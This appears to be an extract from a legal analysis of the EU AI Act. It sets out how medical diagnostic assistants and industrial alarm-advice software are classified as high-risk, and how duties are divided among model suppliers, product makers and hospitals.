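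### General-purpose systems and the status of the draft

The draft's broad view of intended purpose matters most for general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats it as high-risk.

Taken literally, the Commission's position makes a general assistant advertised "for any task" high-risk, because an emergency dispatcher could use it to grade calls. The Court of Justice probably would not go that far, because the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses beyond the intended purpose. Still, a provider can easily avoid the argument by excluding emergency triage, benefit decisions and insurance pricing in every document, and by not advertising the assistant for those uses.

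This guidance is still a draft, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page lists as open for comments until 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it had not appeared by early December. The draft's definition of a safety component is already out of date because it predates the 2026 amendment, though this hardly affects software that is itself a device. The lack of worked medical examples in the part on the product route matters more to medical companies, although the Commission says that guidance for individual sectors may follow.

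### Example A and three variants

Example A meets both conditions of the product route whether it is in class IIb or class III, so its high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028. Annex III doesn't cover the tool as described, because it proposes diagnoses and doses for a patient the doctor is already treating and does not decide who is seen first or who is entitled to care.

That would change if the maker added a screen that sorted waiting patients by urgency. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both routes to such a device, but the wording is less clear. The European Commission first says that a triage tool that is a device is "also" high-risk under the product route if it meets the conditions, then says that Annex III applies if the product route does not. Until someone settles the point, December 2027 remains the safer date to plan for.

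With a **symptom diary**, the patient types a few lines each evening, and a language model turns them into dated entries and forwards them to the clinic without comment. Marsfeldt and colleagues would probably put this in class I, and under MDCG 2019-11 it may not be a device at all. In either case it needs no notified body and is not listed in Annex III, so it is not high-risk. But one more line in the model's standing instructions could make it tell patients that their headaches look like migraine. That would put the diary in class IIa or higher and make it high-risk, and the maker would need a full conformity assessment before selling the new version.

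The **hospital-built tool** is a copy of Example A that a hospital's own developers make for their emergency department, using the same outside language model. The copy is also a device, in the same class as the original, but it is not high-risk under the product route if the hospital meets the conditions of Article 5(5). The condition about equivalent products could become the hardest to meet. Once Example A is on sale with a certificate, the hospital has to explain why Example A does not meet its patients' needs, and the lower cost of its own tool is not a sufficient reason. The hospital would also lose the exemption if it gave the software to another hospital that is a separate legal entity.

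Annex III has no exemption for hospitals. If the tool also ranked patients in the waiting room, it would be high-risk, and the hospital would have the provider's duties.

An **emergency-call triage assistant**, which transcribes the call and suggests an urgency level, is high-risk under Annex III even though the call-taker makes the decision. The draft contains an almost identical example. The exemption does not apply, because an urgency level is a specific evaluation of the case, and deriving it from what callers say about their health is probably profiling. The assistant may also be a medical device, since it assesses an individual patient. A version that only transcribed calls would fall outside the emergency entry.

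### Whether the line is in the right place

One objection is that this scheme classifies tools by certification rather than danger. The hospital's copy of Example A can propose the same wrong dose as the original, yet only the original, which a notified body has examined, has to meet the Act's requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight. On this view, the Act adds duties for tools that outsiders already check but not for those that nobody checks. Raposo's complaint about excessive demands on high-risk AI is consistent with this objection, though it concerns only the burden on certified products.

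A tool's status under the Act still depends on how dangerous it is, but indirectly. The European Commission stresses that the Act builds on each sector's own risk classes and does not grade products a second time. Legislators required a notified body where they thought a product could do serious harm, so certified tools carry more duties because they are more dangerous. Tools outside the high-risk class are still regulated, since the MDR applies to class I and in-house devices.

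This reply is convincing for class I software, because the few software products in that class can seldom cause serious harm. The complaint that certified devices face double burdens has some merit, but the Commission's forthcoming rules on overlapping duties may ease those burdens.

The reply is much weaker for hospital-built tools, because their exemption doesn't depend on risk. A class III tool qualifies on the same terms as a class IIa one. The Medical Device Coordination Group acknowledges that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so a hospital that meets the MDR's conditions may have done nothing about those risks. The case for leniency is weaker when the main component is a language model that another company runs and updates, because it usually rests on the hospital knowing its patients and being able to fix its own device quickly. Language models also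 make such tools much cheaper to build, so a hospital may be tempted to build one and avoid the duties that come with a certified product. The condition about equivalent products limits this, but the hospital writes its own justification, and no notified body reviews it.

The Commission could close the gap without new legislation by using its power to add uses to Annex III. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk comparable to that of the uses already listed. Diagnosis in hospitals might fit under essential services. The current rules are inconsistent because, on the Commission's reading of the biometrics entry, they treat a hospital-built tool that sorts patients by how they walk as high-risk, but not one that proposes drug doses.

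## Deciding which industrial safety systems are covered

Example B is software that reads a plant's alarms and recommends an action to the operator. Whether it is high-risk depends on whether it is a "safety component" and whether it belongs to a product or a kind of infrastructure that the Act covers. The software's maker has no table of risk classes to consult, unlike a medical device maker. The 2026 amendment changed the rules on safety components and moved machinery to a different part of the Act.

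### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or of an AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of people or property. The amendment kept both tests but specified that a component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The European Parliament and Council thought the old wording was too unclear for providers to apply and was likely to make too many systems high-risk.

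The provider sets the intended purpose, so it largely controls the outcome of the purpose test. It has less control over the failure test, which depends on what the product does when the AI goes wrong. The European Commission's draft guidelines illustrate the difference with household gas appliances. Software that optimises combustion to save energy is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. Software that learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

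The draft quotes the old definition, but its examples of safety functions are still useful because it explains the term in almost the same words as the amendment. The examples include detecting abnormal behaviour, detecting that a safety-related part has worn out, preventing a machine from starting, triggering a safe stop, and supervising another safety system.

The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6:

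- Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c) concerns the other condition of the product route, the third-party assessment. An assessment that a product needs solely because of other risks, such as radio interference that harms nobody, does not count.

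The override leaves out property, which the definition includes. Suppose an optimiser's failure could wreck an unattended compressor but could not hurt anyone. The optimiser would be a safety component under the definition, but Article 6(1a) may exclude it, and Article 6(1b) would not override that exclusion. The override also applies to failures that "would" endanger people, whereas the Commission's draft uses "could". The practical difference may be small, since the Commission already requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm.

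### Software that only advises

The maker of Example B might argue that advice to an operator is "user assistance" and therefore outside the definition. The amendment's preamble gives this argument some support, because it lists user assistance among the functions that are not safety functions and attaches the words "non-safety related" only to quality control. In Article 6(1a), however, those words come before the whole list. The article is binding and the preamble only helps to interpret it, so the better reading is that the exclusion covers assistance with matters other than safety. It therefore covers an assistant that drafts the shift report, but not one that tells an operator which valve to close during a dangerous fault.

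The maker could instead define the purpose as getting production running again quickly. Its sales material would have to match, because a promise there to prevent accidents would defeat the argument. The failure test would still apply. The European Commission counts incorrect and late outputs as malfunctions, and says that a system can endanger people by leaving a product in an unsafe state or preventing a protective response. If a language model wrongly attributes a burst of alarms to a faulty sensor while the pressure is rising, and the operator believes it, the software has endangered people in this way.

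It is hard to say how much the operator's judgement changes this. Example B cannot move a valve, and a trained person can reject its advice. But a plant would buy the software because its operators cannot sort through dozens of alarms in a few minutes, and with so little time they would also struggle to check its advice. Neither Article 6(1a) nor Article 6(1b) mentions human review.

The hazard analyses that process engineers already do can help show whether the software's failure would endanger anyone. They list the layers of protection against each possible accident, such as a relief valve or an automatic shutdown, and sometimes count the operator's response to an alarm as one of them. Bad advice mainly disrupts production if the automatic layers would prevent injury whatever the operator did. But if the plant relies on the operator's response, bad advice can remove a layer of protection,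 and it is hard to argue that the software's failure would not endanger anyone. The maker of Example B should ask its customers whether their plants rely on the operator's response to prevent injury before it claims the exclusion.

Whatever the answer, Example B as described probably has a safety purpose and is a safety component, because it recommends actions during serious faults. Being a safety component does not by itself make it high-risk.

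### The industrial products that stay in Section A

After the machinery change, Section A still contains six laws that matter to industrial companies. The AI examples for the first four come from the Commission's draft, and the one for protective equipment is invented.

| Product law | AI that could be a safety component | Limit on the law or the high-risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts (Directive 2014/33/EU) | Door control that detects obstacles | Covers lifts permanently serving buildings and constructions |
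| Pressure equipment (Directive 2014/68/EU) | Predicting runaway pressure and triggering a shutdown | The lowest hazard category needs no notified body |
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres (Directive 2014/34/EU) | Monitoring gas concentrations and commanding a shutdown | The need for a notified body depends on the equipment's category |
| Gas appliances (Regulation (EU) 2016/426) | Combustion control whose failure could produce carbon monoxide | Excludes appliances designed for industrial processes on industrial premises |
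| Personal protective equipment (Regulation (EU) 2016/425) | A suit that warns its wearer of dangerous heat | The simplest category needs no notified body |
| Radio equipment (Directive 2014/53/EU) | A wireless alarm that detects danger | Article 6(1c) disregards assessments required only for non-safety risks |

The last row matters because much industrial equipment now contains a radio. The European Commission notes that makers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves, so when they do need a notified body, it is usually for a reason other than safety, such as use of the radio spectrum. Software in a control room therefore doesn't become high-risk just because it runs on a wireless tablet.

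A more basic question for Example B under these laws is whether it is part of a product at all. In the Commission's draft, an AI system is a safety component of a product only if it is, or is intended to be, part of that product, even if the provider also sells it separately. Pressure vessels and gas detectors are products, but a whole chemical site normally is not. Software that reads alarms from across the site may therefore have a safety purpose without being part of any one regulated product.

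### What the move to Section B does to machinery

Machinery has its own new law, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers by the sourcing company Hansato.

The Machinery Regulation contains rules on AI. Part A of its Annex I covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as machinery with such systems built in. Their makers must use a notified body, even if they follow harmonised standards. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep it for a year.

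The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could be read narrowly, as a system that keeps learning after sale, or broadly, to include any system that acquired its behaviour through training. Most products built on language models use a model that stays fixed between updates, so they would be self-evolving only on the broad reading. A maker should get a notified body's view before relying on the narrow reading.

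Because machinery is now in Section B, most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. For high-risk AI in machinery, the European Parliament and Council kept only these provisions:

- Article 6(1), which classifies the system.
- Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests in real-world conditions.
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review.

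The rules on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under an authority's supervision, will also apply once machinery law includes the AI requirements. The list of applicable articles omits Articles 3(14) and 6(1a) to 6(1c), but these presumably apply too, because nobody can apply Article 6(1) without knowing what a safety component is.

The Commission is to supply the missing requirements through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under a power from Parliament and the Council. These acts must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties start for Section A products.

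Until machinery law has its own standards for high-risk AI, makers can follow the AI Act's standards and get a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. This doesn't help much yet. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published.

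### Critical infrastructure under Annex III

One entry in Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not require the AI to be part of a regulated product, so it suits control-room software much better than the product route does.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrow the entry in two ways. First, a member state must have identified the operator as critical under Directive (EU) 2022/2557 on the resilience of critical entities. But that directive defines critical infrastructure only by whether it is necessary for an essential service, so a court could decide that the entry covers a gas supplier's software even if no member state has identified the supplier as critical.

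The condition is also awkward in practice, because a provider may not know which customers are on the list. The European Commission replies that operators can demand compliant software in their contracts without revealing their status, and that providers can build to the high-risk requirements whoever the customer is. This protects sensitive information, but a provider may have to comply without knowing whether the law requires it.

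The draft's other limit is that the software must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented" are outside the entry, as are those used solely for cybersecurity. The examples are difficult to reconcile:

| Area | Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Sensing pressure in a drinking-water system | Yes |
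| Gas | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance | No |
| Heating | Patrolling a heating plant with robots that only detect problems | No |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Electricity | Warning the control centre of an outage so that operators can switch loads | No |
| Road traffic | Translating between a control centre and drivers in real time | Yes |
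| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |

Both electricity tools find anomalies and leave the decision to a person. The Commission excludes the outage warning tool because it is one precaution among several, only adds to the operator's options, and is not essential to safe operation. The Commission does not explain why the same reasoning doesn't exclude the other tool. The translation tool, whose job a language model could easily do, is an even odder case. It only passes on information and protects nothing physical, yet it is high-risk because it contributes to safety.

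The pipeline example also conflicts with the Commission's list of safety functions, which includes detecting a need for maintenance where neglect could lead directly to harm. The likely explanation is that the pipeline's safety systems work independently of the AI, and the Commission advises providers to consider whether a redundant system would prevent the harm.

The amendment casts doubt on part of this approach. For infrastructure, the Commission accepts only systems with one of the listed safety functions and does not apply the failure test separately. But the definition in Article 3(14) includes that test, and Article 6(1b) now reinforces it. Calling software "informational" should not be enough to keep it out of the high-risk class if wrong advice from it would put people in danger.

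### Example B in three settings

Suppose first that a national gas network uses Example B in its control room, and the government has identified the operator as critical. The software recommends closing valves or reducing pressure during a fault. This is closer to the electricity tool that supports shutdown decisions than to the one that predicts outages. The maker could cite independent pressure protection and the pipeline example, but that example concerns maintenance planning, which gives a person much more time to think. The software is probably high-risk under Annex III, with duties from 2 December 2027. The exemption for minor tasks is unlikely to help, because recommending that a particular valve be closed goes beyond preparing for the operator's assessment.

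If the Commission's interpretation stands, a small local network that the government has not identified as critical could use the same software without it being classed as high-risk. Gas compressors are machinery, so an AI safety component built into one may fall under both Annex III and Section B. The amendment has a rule for systems that fall under both Annex III and Section A, but it leaves this overlap unsettled.

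In the second setting, a food factory uses the software beside a packaging robot. If the software explains jams and suggests a new tension for the plastic film, it helps with production and falls under the exclusion in Article 6(1a), provided that bad advice would not put anyone in danger. If it tells workers when they can safely enter the robot's enclosure, it has a safety purpose, but it is high-risk only if it belongs to a category in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation and is either part of the machine or itself a product under machinery law. Advice that a worker can ignore hardly "ensures" a safety function, so Example B as described probably doesn't belong in Annex I.

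The result changes if the maker connects the software to a camera and lets it stop the robot when it detects a person. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example of a safety component. If the system also counts as self-evolving, its maker will need a notified body to assess it from January 2027, and the system will be high-risk under Article 6(1) from August 2028. Its technical duties will come from machinery law, and the AI-specific duties among them will depend on the delegated acts.

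The third setting is a chemical plant, where a runaway reaction can overheat a reactor and burst it. Annex III does not mention chemical production, but the reactor vessel is pressure equipment. If a notified body must assess the vessel, AI that the manufacturer supplies as part of its protection system, to predict runaway pressure and shut the reactor down, would be high-risk from 2 August 2028. By contrast, the plant buys Example B separately to interpret alarms from the whole site, and the software controls nothing. The directive on explosive atmospheres covers some safety and control devices outside the hazardous area, but software that can only display advice is unlikely to be one.

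Example B, at the chemical plant, is therefore not high-risk under any of the Act's routes, although a wrong answer there could kill more people than one at the packaging line. Other laws still apply, including the Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU), which requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to manage the risk of major accidents. That should include risks from the software their control rooms rely on. But the directive places no duties on the software company, so unless its customer insists, the company does not have to test the language model, keep logs or design for human oversight as the AI Act would require for a high-risk system.

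Besides chemicals, the European Commission leaves oil, hydrogen and safety components in nuclear energy production out of the infrastructure entry, though the electrical parts of a nuclear plant may be covered. Nuclear plants have their own strict safety law. For oil refineries, the result is much the same as for the chemical plant, and it is hard to justify by the level of danger.

### The dispute over machinery

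The European Parliament and Council wrote that they moved machinery out of Section A mainly because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap and because the specific nature of the sector called for simpler rules. They also insisted that protection remain consistent with the AI Act. Cuatrecasas explains that Parliament had wanted to move every Section A law, but the final text moved only machinery. A separate proposal would now move medical devices too.

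*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that parts of the manufacturing industry lobbied for simpler compliance in the name of European competitiveness. A company that makes packaging robots can reasonably prefer a single rulebook, especially when it already has to prepare for a new machinery law in 2027.

Ståhl and Romani write for the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposes the move. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage and the driver has to stop the vehicle. Nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that the AI Act would have addressed such failures, that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, and that the rules for machinery are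 now uncertain until 2028. In their view, standards can't replace the missing obligations, because a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement and can't create one.

The complaint about limbo is weakened by the fact that the same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for all Annex I products to August 2028. Leaving machinery in Section A would not have brought them into force any sooner. The Machinery Regulation also covers more than Ståhl and Romani suggest. If the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving, its maker will need a notified body and the control system will have to record its safety-related decisions. But those records are meant to prove compliance to authorities, so the driver's safety representative may never see them. The unions are right that machinery law has no equivalent yet to the AI Act's rules on data quality and bias.

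They are also right that the AI Act already had ways to limit duplication. Makers could cover AI risks in their existing risk and quality management systems. The legislators' preamble recommends this for the products that remain in Section A, but doesn't explain why it was inadequate for machinery.

The larger risk is delay. If the Commission does nothing, the high-risk duties will still start in August 2028 for pressure equipment, but not for machinery, because the machinery duties depend on a delegated act. Ståhl and Romani want the Commission to publish a timetable with milestones and to finish well before the deadline. This is a modest request, given that the standards are late and the Commission missed its own deadline for the classification guidelines.

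Workers may lose some protection even if the Commission adopts the delegated acts on time. The amendment specifies which parts of the AI Act those acts must reflect, and it omits the article on deployers' duties. That article requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. General workplace safety law would still require employers to consult workers about new technology, but the AI Act's specific duty would cover high-risk AI in a lift or a pressure vessel and not the AI that brakes a forklift.

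## Dividing the duties among model supplier, product maker and user

In Example A, the software company must meet nearly all of the technical requirements for the high-risk system, even though it did not train the language model that writes the advice. The hospital, as deployer, has lighter duties under Article 26. It mainly has to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and retain the logs it controls.

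The model company's duties are in a separate chapter of the Act. Only systems can be high-risk, so a model doesn't become high-risk when a customer builds a medical device on it, and its supplier doesn't have to test it for that use. Companies often hold several roles at once, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an overview by the law firm Mayer Brown. A model company that sold its own diagnostic software would have the duties of both a model supplier and a product maker.

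### What a model supplier must do

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify a model as general-purpose mainly by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train it. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however large it is. If the maker of Example A added a dictation feature built on such a model, the feature's supplier would have none of the duties below.

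Article 53 gives suppliers of general-purpose models four main duties:

- Write technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- Give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
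- Publish a summary of the content used in training.

Model suppliers must give product makers certain information without waiting for a request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This information covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture, the input and output formats, instructions for integration, and the type, origin and curation of the training and testing data. Only the documentation for authorities lists the computing resources and energy used to build the model.

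Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The supplier must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. It planned to review the compute threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

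Under Article 55, the supplier of such a model must evaluate it, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack. The leading commercial models are very probably above the threshold, so the maker of Example A will often buy from a supplier with these duties. They give the maker only limited help, because the evaluations concentrate on large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A supplier could do them all thoroughly without checking whether the model confuses milligrams with micrograms.

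### What the Code of Practice gives product makers

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A supplier can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but the Commission notes that it does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

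Product makers benefit mainly from the transparency chapter. Signatories fill in a standard documentation form that marks which items product makers should receive, and they publish a contact point for requests. They also agree to answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. The maker of Example A could therefore ask the supplier whether the model has known weaknesses in reading drug names in Polish, and expect a reply. It could not demand the training data, because suppliers may protect their trade secrets.

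OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Suppliers that have not signed have the same legal duties but must show the AI Office by other means that they comply. If a supplier fails to provide the information that Article 53 requires, the product maker can file a reasoned complaint. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model suppliers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

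### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The maker of Example A may want to fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of specialised examples, such as anonymised case records with the correct diagnoses. The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's view is that it does so only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

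Ordinary medical fine-tuning uses far less compute than that. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). Suppose a supplier trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The software company then fine-tunes it on 200,000 case records of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 600 million tokens.

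| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Medical fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 600 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |

The fine-tuning takes 0.004% of the original compute, and the threshold is more than 8,000 times higher. The company only needs to compare the amounts of text, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations. It would need about 1.7 billion such records to reach the threshold.

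A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute has to use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The fine-tuning in the example is still about 130 times below the lower threshold. However, training the same model on 100 billion tokens of medical literature would take about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than 1% of the original compute but above the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A company planning such training should therefore get the original figure from its supplier or estimate it.

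Many suppliers offer fine-tuning over an API, where the customer sends the examples and the supplier trains and keeps the modified model. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified it. Control over the model's parameters may be an important factor, which would favour treating the supplier as the one who modified it.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

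A software company is more likely to become a model provider by overlooking a licence clause. A supplier may make its model available outside the EU and clearly exclude distribution and use in the EU. If a software company builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats the company as the model's provider. The company would then have to document training it had no part in.

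### Taking over as provider of a high-risk system

The compute test concerns only the rules for models. Article 25(1) sets out when a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's duties for a system that is already on the market or in service. It does so if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, as a hospital group would by offering Example A under its own brand;
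- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk, for example by replacing Example A's language model in a way the original assessment did not foresee; or
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

The European Commission accepts that a contract can allocate the duties differently when a system is rebranded. The hospital group could therefore use its own brand and leave the software company responsible for those duties.

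Article 25(3) has a separate rule for safety components in products under Section A laws. If a pump manufacturer buys a language-model warning function from a software company and sells it in the pump under its own name, the manufacturer is the provider of that function. Similarly, under Article 16 of the MDR, someone who rebrands a medical device, changes its purpose or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance can take on the manufacturer's obligations.

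### A hospital that configures a general chatbot

If a hospital licenses a general assistant for all its staff and its emergency doctors start using it for diagnosis, the hospital may have changed the assistant's intended purpose, even though it did not write the software or train the model.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a similar case in recruitment. A company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for ranking CVs becomes a provider, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when its personnel staff merely ask its general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for becoming a provider could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. The paper was written for the think tank CERRE, in a series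 that received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells such assistants.

For a hospital, the result also depends on the exemption for in-house devices in Article 5(5) of the MDR:

| What the hospital does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| One doctor occasionally types in a case, and hospital policy does not provide for it | The hospital remains a deployer |
| A written protocol tells doctors to ask the assistant for possible diagnoses | The hospital has probably given it a medical purpose |
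| The hospital writes standing instructions for diagnosis and connects patient records | The hospital has made a device, and is the provider of a high-risk system unless the in-house exemption applies |
| The configured tool also ranks patients in the waiting room | The hospital is the provider of a high-risk system under Annex III |

Under Article 25(1), a hospital that changes a system's purpose becomes its provider only if the change makes the system high-risk. A valid in-house medical device is not high-risk under the product route, so a hospital can turn a chatbot into one without becoming the provider of a high-risk system.

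Relying on this exemption would be risky for a hospital, because it may no longer apply once a product like Example A is on sale, and the hospital would then have all the provider's duties. An authority might also doubt that writing instructions for another company's chatbot counts as making a device in-house.

An assistant that plans and uses other software on its own might, if given access to a hospital's systems, begin sorting emergency patients by urgency although nobody set it up to do so. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because it assumes that somebody deliberately chose the new purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be a good place to address this.

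### What suppliers must do to help

Under the 2026 amendment, suppliers of general-purpose models must cooperate with makers of high-risk systems, and authorities can punish breaches. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported both changes when parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to them. The rules are in Articles 25(2) and 25(4), which cover different relationships.

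Article 25(2) applies when someone has taken over as provider under Article 25(1). In the version adopted by the European Parliament and Council, the original provider must give the new provider the necessary information and the reasonably expected technical access and assistance. Where relevant, this includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

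The original provider has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The supplier of a general chatbot can therefore forbid high-risk use and owe no help to a hospital that configures the chatbot for triage anyway. However, a ban in the terms of service may not always be clear enough. When classifying systems, the European Commission would disregard exclusions that the provider's marketing contradicts. By the same reasoning, a supplier that advertises its assistant to emergency departments should still have these duties.

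Article 25(4) fits Example A better, because the software company has built a new system on a supplier's model. The paragraph requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the software company needs to comply fully with the Act. It has no opt-out, but it does not clearly oblige a supplier to accept medical device makers as customers. A supplier can forbid use in medical devices in its terms and refuse to sign an agreement, which leaves a maker who goes ahead without either permission or the agreement.

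Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, services, processes and components from its requirement for a written agreement with the product maker, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Article 53 does exempt suppliers of open-source models from documenting them for product makers, unless the model has systemic risk. A software company that downloads a smaller open-source model may therefore receive no Article 53 documentation, yet still need a written agreement with a supplier it has never dealt with. The licence is arguably a written agreement, but it is unlikely to specify technical assistance.

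The Article 53 exemption covers only some of the models commonly called "open". The European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence that limits the model to research, or requires large users to buy a separate licence, does not qualify. The supplier must also publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, including its limitations, so a product maker still gets some documentation.

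The amendment extends the Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, to breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4). For small and medium-sized companies, including the newly defined small mid-caps, the limit is the lower figure. Article 25(4) binds both parties, so an authority could also fine a small software company for lacking an agreement that a much larger supplier refused to sign. That would be harsh, but the amended law tells member states to consider smaller companies' interests when they impose penalties.

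Article 25 is among the postponed provisions. Until it applies, product makers have to rely on Article 53 and whatever they can negotiate. Two groups may get less than this:

- **Medical device makers.** Article 25 is among the provisions that the Commission may limit where a Section A law gives equal or better protection. The case for doing so seems weak, because the MDR makes manufacturers control their suppliers but does not oblige a model company to help them.
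- **Machinery makers.** The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law omits Article 25. A robot maker that builds in a language model may therefore never gain an equivalent right to its supplier's help.

### What the maker of Example A should ask for

The table compares what the software company needs with what it can usually get without special negotiation.

| Needed from the model supplier | Usually available |
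|---|---|
| Permission to use the model in a certified medical device | Depends on the supplier, and some standard terms forbid it |
| Architecture, formats and instructions for integration | Yes, under Article 53 |
| Origin and selection of training data, including medical data | A general description, seldom enough to judge which patient groups the data represents |
| Known failure modes in diagnosis and dosing | General limitations and test scores, rarely error rates for a particular clinical task |
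| Access to a fixed version for testing | Ordinary API access, with no guarantee that the version will remain available |
| Warning before the model changes | Often some notice of retirement, but not necessarily enough time for a new assessment |
| Help with a notified body's questions, including access to the model if necessary | Normally only by separate agreement |
| Prompt news of faults found elsewhere | Public notices, with no promise to investigate a particular hospital's case |

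The product maker should first check that the model supplier permits the intended use, because suppliers' terms differ a good deal. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement of a licensed professional, and the automation of high-stakes medical decisions without human review. Example A could comply, since a doctor makes every decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review healthcare advice that reaches consumers. Google's standard 2025 terms for its Gemini API were stricter and ruled out use in clinical practice and any use that required a device regulator's approval. Under these terms, the maker of Example A would have needed a separate agreement with Google before building on Gemini.

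Suppliers often revise these terms, so the maker should keep a copy of the version it accepted and get the permission written into a signed contract. Otherwise, the supplier could withdraw permission by editing a web page, which could force a certified device off the market.

### Whether a contract can close the gap

In the Act's preamble, legislators wrote that suppliers should provide the necessary information, capabilities and technical access by written agreement (*Recital 88*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The new fines give suppliers a reason to take requests for such agreements seriously, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would spare small companies the cost of drafting their own. A supplier can promise most of the missing items without revealing secrets. It can agree to keep a version available for three years, give six months' notice of changes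 and name an engineer to answer an assessor's questions.

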